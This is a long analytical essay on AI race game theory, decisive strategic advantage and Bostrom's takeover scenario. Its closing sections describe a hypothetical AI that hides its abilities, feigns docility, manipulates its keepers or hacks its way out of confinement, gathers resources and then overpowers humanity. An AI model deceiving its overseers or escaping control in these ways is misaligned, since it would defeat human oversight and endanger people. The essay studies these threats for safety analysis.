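4. With probability s, the winner's AI works. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster.
5. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. After a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. A team can raise its score by at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. Doing so will seldom change who wins if μ is 10, but it nearly always will if μ is 0.1.

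Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster. An enmity of 1 is extreme if the disaster is human extinction. If a team considered the gap between victory and extinction ten times as large as the gap between victory and defeat, its e would be only 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

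In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it step by step, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

### How much safety each team chooses

The answer depends on what the teams know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its staff and budget but not how hard AI is to build.

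If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one of them reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε. It gains a win whenever its capability lies within ε below that of its best rival, which happens with probability ε/μ. The rival's AI would have worked with probability s and left the team with 1 − e instead of 1, so each extra win is worth s × e. But the team also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

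ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, so s = μ / (ne)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The same limit applies in the other two cases.

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level s(c) that depends on c. As long as more capable teams still get higher scores, a team with capability c wins when all the others are weaker, which has probability (c/μ)^(n−1). By cutting its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals who are slightly more capable. Scores rise by 1 − s′(c) for each unit of capability, where s′ is the slope of s, so it overtakes those up to ε/(1 − s′) above it. Its chance of winning rises by

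ε × (n − 1) × c^(n−2) / ((1 − s′) × μ^(n−1))

Each extra win is again worth s × e, and the loss is ε × (c/μ)^(n−1). Setting them equal and cancelling the common factors leaves

s × e × (n − 1) = c × (1 − s′)

A straight line through zero, s = kc, solves this if k × e × (n − 1) = 1 − k. That makes k equal to 1/(ne − e + 1), so

s = c / (ne − e + 1)

More capable teams take more precautions, because they expect to win without gambling.

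If every team knows every capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. When the leader chooses s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3, that level is 0.3 at e = 1 and 0.6 at e = 0.5. The runner-up chooses 1 − e times the leader's level. This puts it even with the leader, which would lose the race if it took any more precautions.

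### Two teams

With two teams and μ = 1, the probabilities of disaster are:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety | Disaster at e = 1 | Disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ / (ne) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only their own | c / (ne − e + 1) | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Everyone's | Δ / e | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Averages are enough to check most of these results. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. A winner that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/2 at e = 1, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. At e = 0.5 it chooses c/1.5, which averages 4/9. When both capabilities are public, the gap between them averages 1/3, and at e = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap. At e = 0.5 its safety is twice the gap, up to the maximum of 1. The gap is at least 0.5 in a quarter of races, so the winner of those is fully careful, and safety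 across all races averages 7/12.

The race leaves both teams worse off by their own standards. At e = 1, with no information, each team wins half the time and its AI then works half the time, for an expected payoff of 1/4. If both took full precautions, each would get 1/2. But a team that cut its safety by 0.01 against a fully careful rival would gain 0.01 from winning more often and lose only 0.005 from the extra risk, so neither would stay careful without an agreement.

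### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues state in the abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. The table supports this for knowledge of a team's own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well makes no difference at e = 1 and makes the race safer at e = 0.5.

The pattern in the table holds more generally. With two teams and μ no larger than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − 2μ/(3 + 3e) if each team knows only its own capability and 1 − μ/(3e) if each also knows the other's. The risk is lower in the second case whenever e is below 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public knowledge can be safer when μ and e are low, but they leave this qualification out of the abstract and conclusion.

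Their claim does hold when skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is zero if teams have no information, about 1.3 percent if they know only their own capabilities, and about 9.7 percent if they know both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner requires both teams to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When they are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. At e = 0.5, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge once μ exceeds 5/3.

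Adding teams can raise or lower the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 1/2 to 4/5. If teams know only their own capabilities and e = 0.5, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent at μ = 1 but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent at μ = 5, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also recommended building trust between teams and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions gives the least advantage.

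### A prize for the first finisher only

All these results depend on the assumption that only the first AI matters. Armstrong and colleagues cite Good and Chalmers in assuming that it will be "very powerful and transformative", but they do not argue for this themselves. In their model, the first team to finish gets the whole prize, however small its lead, and the runner-up's AI has no effect. Two years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had treated whether a race was winner-take-all as depending on how quickly technology spreads.

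If the gains spread as Hanson expected, a team would lose little by finishing second. The model can represent this with a low e, which measures how much worse off a team is when a rival succeeds, whether because it hates the rival or because it fears what the rival could do with its AI. Only the fear depends on whether the first team to finish could dominate everyone else. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.1, the chance of disaster is zero with no information and about 10 percent with full information. Much of the danger in those two cases therefore comes from how much a team stands to lose if a rival finishes first.

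When each team knows only its own capability, the danger falls less as e shrinks. It is still 39 percent at e = 0.1, and it stays above a third however small e becomes. If a careful team slowed down, a weaker team that took even fewer precautions would win. The model leaves out negotiation, though teams that hardly cared who won should find it easy to agree on full safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the assumption directly in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. But officials may act on the assumption even if it is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the 2013 model, warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable; in that model, such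 officials would have a high e.

### What later models changed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. Three laboratories each decide how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In his example, if they race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three to the pace best for them jointly would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Removing only the contest eliminates over 90 percent of the difference in risk.

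That share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two main causes, the contest and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the risk it creates. The inputs are also assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and he set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. The result therefore describes what would have to be true for laboratories to race that hard, and is not independent evidence that the prize is so important.

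Gan also found that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. The 2013 model seems to imply the opposite, since two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions at all. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still pull ahead by cutting corners, while in Gan's ideal case every advance immediately belongs to everyone, so nobody can get ahead. He notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and laboratories keep some research private.

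In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach much the same conclusion about the number of competitors as the 2013 paper, but through a different argument. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed and less into safety. In large enough markets, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

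Roussel and colleagues allow the cost of losing control to exceed the value of winning. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is best for each state whatever the other does. If the cost is low and the states are nearly level, both race. In some intermediate cases, both prefer a joint pause, but each fears being the only one to stop.

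The payoffs in the 2013 model can already represent a worse catastrophe, because only the relative distances between outcomes affect a team's choice. If a win is worth 1, finishing second loses W of that value, and losing control forfeits all of it plus a further C, then the equivalent enmity, e, is W/(1 + C). A state that would lose the whole value of winning by finishing second (W = 1), and puts the further loss from losing control at nine times that value (C = 9), has an e of 0.1. The new element is probably the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing, which creates situations where the outcome depends on trust.

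In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium conditions. This makes sense if a state expects the same catastrophe whether it or its rival goes first, since the catastrophe then counts equally against racing and waiting. If a careful winner is safer than a careless one, as in the 2013 model, the size of the catastrophe does affect the choice.

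### Experiments on racing

Two recent experiments tested behaviour in a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but it raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

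The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Attitudes to risk did not predict choices. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, which fits the 2013 result that the runner-up takes fewer precautions than the leader. But the setback affected only the winner's own earnings, so the experiment did not test how people behave when unsafe development could be disastrous for everyone.

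Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had language models play the same game with two to five players. The effect of adding players varied from model to model. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how competing laboratories would behave.

A laggard can also behave differently depending on how far behind it is. In the 2013 model with public information, a wider gap always makes the winner more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high, a wider gap increases the danger, apparently because a state far behind has little chance of winning safely.

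### Luck and secrecy

Later work has changed the paper's claim about information more than its other claims. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance continuously while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Both firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information to decide whether to gamble, but not to catch a rival who breaks an agreement. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond when they see a rival speed up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

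Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the single choice but added luck. For two states with scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the public-information result matches the 2013 result. Knowing nobody's capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, above about 6 in an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and a leader with a rival close behind has more room to be careful.

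Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to show how secrecy can increase danger. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States quickly built its own, and by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a state may race to close a gap that does not exist. It is weaker evidence that the state also becomes careless, because the figures cover only the number of missiles built, not whether the Americans skipped precautions.

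## Decisive strategic advantage and the conditions for winning it

In the 2013 race model, the first team to finish won the whole prize. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first team would be far enough ahead to take it. He called a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the project has enough "technological and other advantages" for "complete world domination".

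The word "complete" in Bostrom's definition excludes an AI that could destroy civilization only by destroying itself too, however dangerous it is. The words "and other" mean that money, allies and surprise can count as well as technology. Bostrom did not put a number on the advantage required. He reasoned instead about the gap between the leading project and the next one, which is easier to estimate. As Grace summarized the chapter, a project gets the advantage if that gap is big enough.

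### The gap between first and second

Bostrom treated the speed of the takeoff as the main influence on the gap between the leading project and its competitors. He thought a fast takeoff would almost certainly leave the first project without a close competitor, a slow one would probably produce several of similar strength, and a moderate one could go either way. In twentieth-century weapons and space programmes, he found that followers mostly trailed the leader by a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

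Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end with very different capabilities. Suppose that each project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and that one is six months behind the other. After nine months, the leader reaches the crossover, where its system begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and three months later the system is strongly superintelligent. The rival doesn't reach the crossover until three months after that. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the leader starts down the other side.

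The growth model that Thorstad criticized illustrates how much the gap could widen. In that model a system doubles in capability every eighteen months until the crossover, then grows towards infinity over the next eighteen. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind the first, the leader is only about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover. Just before the next eighteen months are up, the leader is at a thousand times the crossover level and the follower at less than four times, a ratio of about 260. Thorstad's objection to the model applies to these figures too, but the gap would widen on any curve that gets steeper.

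### What lets a rival catch up

So far, the follower has been assumed to repeat all of the leader's work. Usually it can copy some of it, and Bostrom described imitation as a headwind that slows the leader and helps everyone behind. A leader may also lose its gains to taxes, antitrust law or a government that takes over the project.

Bostrom doubted that rivals gain more and more from copying the leader as the gap grows. A project that falls far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because the leader has moved to a different technology, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A 1970s factory could not make a modern chip even with the complete design. A leader that far ahead might also be able to stop its own leaks or sabotage its rivals.

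If the leader is itself an AI, it may avoid the conflicting goals that limit human organizations. Employees quarrel, leave for competitors and sell secrets, and they are harder to keep in line in larger organizations. An AI's modules need not have goals that differ from the whole system's, so a rival would have no separate interests to exploit. Bostrom expected this to let an AI grow larger and keep secrets better than a company could, though he noted that the old problems would remain as long as people operated the project. The argument also assumes that the modules share one goal, which depends on how engineers build them.

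He thought there was a minimum lag even without secrecy. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, objected that anyone with access to the leader's code could run it, and that a government with such good spies could afford a team to work out how the code functions. Another member, pcm, pointed out that a rival could watch closely without having the code. Years later, Daniel Filan added that a rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was going to lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

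Larks's objection seems stronger now than in 2014. A long and expensive training run produces a file, and a thief who copied it would have most of the result without repeating the work. The thief would still need enough computers to run it and people who know how to improve it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects are on the same exponential curve, the ratio between them depends only on the lag and the doubling time:

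ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If capability doubles every week, a project with a six-month lead is 26 doublings ahead, which makes it about 67 million times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 64, and if it doubles every six months, the ratio is two. A six-month lead can therefore be enormous or modest, which is why Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over how fast one project could grow on its own matters so much here.

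Even a 67-million-fold lead does not by itself amount to dominance. The number depends on what is counted, and more computing power is not the same as more intelligence, as Thorstad's transistor figures illustrate. A project with 67 million times as much computing power, or as many copies of a program, would certainly have a large advantage, but how large would depend on what the extra computing could do.

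The formula also compares the leader only with the runner-up, while the definition requires an advantage over the whole world. One tiny laboratory could be a thousand times as productive as the next and still be weaker than a small country.

On a shared growth curve, the follower reaches the leader's present position six months later. If the leader's growth slows at some physical limit, the follower reaches the same limit within six months and the ratio between them falls back to one. To keep its advantage, the leader must make it lasting before then, for example by disabling the competing projects. That would require factories, weapons or influence over people, which may grow much more slowly than its software.

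The opponent's defences matter as well. The American economy is perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's small nuclear arsenal still makes invading it very unattractive. If domination requires safety from attack, as the EA Forum entry suggests it may, a much larger economy may not be enough to achieve it.

Joshua Fox offered the reading group the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century as an example of how a small force is sometimes enough to conquer an empire. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated millions of people with a few hundred men and no steady reinforcement from Spain. Others objected that the Spaniards also brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity, and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied several years later that an AI could have local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and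 be in charge when the war ended.

The allies and the diseases fall under "other advantages", so the Spaniards may well have had a decisive advantage over each empire. But most of that advantage did not come from their technology, and they could not have measured it beforehand by comparing the two sides' output.

### Who builds it and who controls it

Bostrom also considered how large the winning project would be. He thought that emulating a brain or enhancing human intelligence biologically would probably take an industry or a national programme, but he was less sure about AI. A large team would have the advantage if the design had many parts to tune, but a small group, or even a lone hacker, might build a simple design that depended on a few correct principles, especially if others had already published the earlier steps. The leading models of the past few years have come from large companies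 with huge computing budgets, which is evidence so far against the lone hacker possibility.

The people who build a system often do not decide what happens to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists answered to the army, the army answered to the government, and the government answered to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. In practice the voters had little control, because they did not learn about the bomb until the United States had used it.

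Bostrom expected a state to nationalize any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and possibly to acquire projects abroad by theft, bribery or force. Its agencies could track the leader by watching the few best-funded projects, but to prevent all such work they would also have to watch every small group, and in 2014 AI research seemed to need no more than a personal computer. Larks concluded that a government would find it easier to get ahead of small teams with its own team than to ban them all, and that this encourages arms races.

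The agencies might also fail to notice what was happening. In 2014, Bostrom did not think they were looking very hard. He worried that the subject could become a religious or political taboo, that companies would lobby to protect a profitable business, or that leaders would ignore a correct warning. The physicist Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter before President Roosevelt looked into the atomic bomb. Bostrom suggested that activists focus on scenarios in which large powers are not paying attention, since individuals have the most influence there. Grace added that activists could also try to change how much attention those powers pay.

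Several countries could build the system together. A well-funded joint project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if its rivals had to stay small to avoid detection. But the usual precedents, such as the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, were mainly ways of sharing costs, and security concerns make cooperation harder. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him and said the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Larks noted that an AI project is also easier to betray than a nuclear one, because a country that leaves might need only a few stolen thumb drives, rather than reactors and fissile material.

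### Christiano's ten-thousandfold objection

Grace gave part of her post to Paul Christiano, who thought Bostrom had to explain why AI would differ from other technologies. Most inventions spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a better technique does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technique is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group usually does better by selling or leasing its invention, because an invention is worth more when more people use it. In war the seller also has to worry about arming an enemy, but Christiano expected alliances to keep sharing until only a handful of factions remained.

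He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

Even a ten-thousandfold gain on a billion-dollar budget would bring the team to $10 trillion, a modest share of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced in 2014. A thousandfold gain would bring it to $1 trillion, which Christiano noted was less than world military spending. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion, so the required gain shrinks as AI companies grow.

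By the lag formula, a 10,000-fold lead requires the leader to be a little over thirteen doublings ahead. That is about three months if capability doubles every week, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every six months.

A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement that a project produce half of everything was too strong. Controlling one well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project that stole wealth faster than the world economy created it would also eventually own most of the world's wealth without having produced much. The commenter added that such a project might operate through copied identities, or imitate the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses while undermining the police.

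Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everybody else. He thought AI was more useful for production than for war, which also needs people and equipment. He therefore thought a government was much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to rob the world and get away with it. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in a conflict against an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked close. His reply depends on governments noticing in time, and Bostrom feared they might not.

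Christiano himself suggested a route that he found more realistic, in which the value of some resource could change very suddenly. If the capacity to do AI research went from being a small part of the economy to being most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find that it held 90 percent. Its share would have grown 9,000-fold, close to the gain he had asked for, without the company getting any better at its work. If other people saw the change coming, they would buy into the same resource and bid up its price, so the company would end up with much less. He thought the scenario improbable and expected clearer communication to make it even less likely.

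Christiano did agree with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### One program, many owners

Grace raised a difficulty that does not depend on speed. All the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts, and the program could still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them against each other. She noted that this is the usual outcome with new technology. Electric motors do far more physical work than human muscles, but nobody says the electric motor has an advantage over the world.

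The point also affects who controls the project. A company might sell versions of its AI to many organizations and adapt each to its buyer's goals. Its technology would then be everywhere, but the systems would act for much of society rather than for the company. Grace doubted that companies would struggle to decide whether to sell or to hoard, because she expected one choice to be obviously better in the circumstances. She gave the example of the inventor of writing, who should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

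Her argument depends on the copies serving their different owners. If every copy secretly shared a goal that the owners had not chosen, the copies might act together, much like the loyal modules that Bostrom described. A program that spread through ordinary sales would then be in a better position than one that its makers had kept locked up. Having many owners is therefore not enough to show that power is divided.

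### How long anyone has led since 2023

The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from more than fifty tests into a single index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead was 98 days, held by o1, also from OpenAI. Seventeen models took the lead between GPT-4 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

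This measures how long a model leads, not how long a company does. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before another OpenAI model, o1, replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, which makes leads look shorter. Because the index tracks public releases, a company that kept its best system for its own researchers could be further ahead than any such table shows. Bostrom's argument is about that kind of lead.

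Lags between groups are longer than seven weeks but still short. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. These lags fall at the lower end of the range that Bostrom took from history.

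*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that can be used to convert such a lag into a difference in computing. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three to ten each year, depending on the estimate. Together these give 12- to 50-fold annual growth in what researchers call effective compute. At those rates, a lead of seven weeks means 1.4 to 1.7 times as much effective compute, and a lead of seven months about four to ten times as much. A 10,000-fold advantage would require a lead of two to four years.

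Effective compute is only a rough measure of what a project can do, and good data on training runs since 2024 are scarce, but these ratios are far below 67 million. With lags this short, a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage only if growth became much faster than it has been, or if the project hid a much longer lead.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Growth might speed up if AI systems did more of the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI could keep accelerating with no further increase in researchers or training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest usable version, it happens when

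return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

They set the first term to 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last to 6.5, which means an algorithm 1 percent more efficient raises Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, so one more point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

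They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that the actual figure has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Putting that into the formula gives about 0.6, so the loop does not yet sustain itself. They think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The margin is smaller than it looks. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, which is one of the listed estimates, and nothing else changed, the first term would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent. But the 9 percent comes largely from people's own reports of how much faster they work, and research effort may be growing faster than the formula assumes now that laboratories run so many AI agents. The calculation is a reasonable way to organize the question but can't yet settle it.

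Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a decisive strategic advantage either. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the parts it can't improve limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm. A leader could pull ahead during such a spurt, but its rivals would catch up when progress stalled.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. A project might become very good at optimizing algorithms without getting much better at logistics or diplomacy. Since the definition requires complete world domination, a narrow intelligence explosion would help only to the extent that narrow capabilities could produce broad ones, which may depend on data that better algorithms do not supply.

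Revenue can create a slower feedback loop. A company with a more capable model earns more and can spend the income on chips and data for the next one. This could widen a leader's gap over the years, but because it depends on sales, it rewards the company for spreading its technology rather than hiding it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the case that Yudkowsky's k left open, in which shared improvements make the research community as a whole self-amplifying even though no single member is. In this model, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. A government that waited for visible acceleration before intervening might therefore act late, even if its agencies were paying attention.

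## Cognitive superpowers and the AI takeover scenario

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned from how one project might gain a large lead to what a machine could do with it. He imagined a digital superintelligence that has no equal and wants to control the world, and asked whether it would succeed. He left its motives for the next chapter, though Omohundro had already argued that almost any goal might lead a machine to seek power.

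Bostrom listed six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power. A system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding superpower. He did not think a single scale such as IQ could describe what an AI can do. IQ scores are useful because researchers know how they relate to success at school and at work, but nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, since it might only have special tricks for solving test questions.

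| Superpower | Skills | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Makes the system itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaches distant goals and overcomes intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people, persuasion | Recruits helpers, sways governments, talks keepers into releasing the AI |
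| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Captures computers, money and infrastructure, or breaks out of confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | Provides weapons, surveillance and the means to colonize space |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that pays | Earns money to buy influence, services and hardware |

### Better than the rest of the world combined

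Each superpower is relative to what others can do. An AI has the technology research, intelligence amplification or economic productivity superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic productivity superpower, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger.

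For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, Bostrom compares the agent with its rivals, the people it wants to influence, and security experts, respectively. The reading group's summary, Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), applies the combined standard to all six superpowers. That fits Bostrom's conclusion that only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. Two laboratories can't each do more research than the rest of the world, since the rest of the world includes the other laboratory. But two AIs could each be able to break into any system that people defend. In an endnote, Bostrom allows a looser sense in which both would have the hacking superpower, because the comparison leaves out the other AI.

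Bostrom says that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers. This does not follow from his definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with human performance, because a superpower requires a large lead over everyone else. Two evenly matched superintelligences could both be far better than any human engineer, yet neither would out-research the rest of the world. A single superintelligence on one slow computer might get less engineering done than ten million people. A reader who assumes that an AI has several superpowers has therefore already assumed most of what a decisive strategic advantage requires.

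### Using one superpower to get the others

Bostrom thought an early AI might fit the common image of an intelligent machine as a brilliant but socially awkward person, because the skills that help it improve itself are mostly technical. But he thought a system good enough at improving itself could then develop the skills it lacked, such as empathy or political judgement, as extra modules.

Intelligence amplification is the most direct route to the other superpowers, but not the only one. An AI with the strategizing superpower could make itself the focus of human researchers' work and let them improve it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* added that an AI could persuade researchers to help, or earn or steal the money to hire them.

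An AI might also have one superpower without the others. A huge collection of human-like minds could out-produce the world economy without being very good at strategy. An AI that simulates molecules might design revolutionary technology but be able to do nothing else. Bostrom doubted this second case because a useful engineer has to interpret vague requests, anticipate malfunctions and obtain materials, which may take a broad range of abilities.

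The reading group discussed a narrow AI that only trades shares. One member feared it could gather trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them. A third said that a trader who wanted more than billions would have to buy companies and run them. To overcome either obstacle, the trading program would need a skill it lacks, which supports Bostrom's suspicion that lopsided systems run into limits.

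However, an AI may be slow to use one skill to gain another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that human cognitive abilities sometimes support one another but are sometimes unrelated or interfere with each other. A member of the reading group suggested that an AI might lose what it had learned each time it redesigned itself, so it would make sense to learn only AI research until the design was final and everything else afterwards. But military and government secrets are not in books, and trial and error takes time, perhaps enough for a competing project to start its own takeoff.

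### Four phases of a takeover

Bostrom combined the superpowers into a scenario with four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build what he calls a seed AI, a system that can improve its own intelligence. The programmers do most of the work at first, and the system gradually takes over more of it.

The *recursive self-improvement* phase begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI gains the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent.

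During *covert preparation*, the AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities from the programmers, who might raise the alarm. It may pretend to be docile. If it runs on an isolated computer, it talks its keepers into connecting it to the internet or finds a security flaw. It then gathers money and computing power, and acts in the physical world through hacked machines or people it has hired or persuaded. Bostrom thought that one easily influenced human accomplice would probably be enough.

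The *overt implementation* phase starts once the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. The AI might attack humanity with a weapon it had prepared in advance. If it was sure nobody could interfere, it might instead start building power plants and factories, and people would die because these destroyed their habitat. Bostrom also mentions takeovers through politics or financial markets, which he expects to be slower.

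Bostrom does not say when the AI gains its decisive strategic advantage. He writes that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have one, which places the advantage at the end of the self-improvement phase. But an AI that could already dominate the world openly would have no need to hide. During covert preparation its makers might still be able to stop it by cutting the power, so it is ahead only as long as they don't find out. If surprise counts among the "other advantages" in Bostrom's definition, the AI has a decisive advantage throughout the covert phase. If the advantage has to survive discovery, the AI gains it only at the start of overt implementation, and people might still stop it before then.

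Bostrom argues that the system itself could hold the decisive strategic advantage and prevail against the project's leaders as well as the rest of the world. The leaders may believe the advantage is theirs because they own the machine.

### What each phase needs

| Phase | What has to be true |
|---|---|
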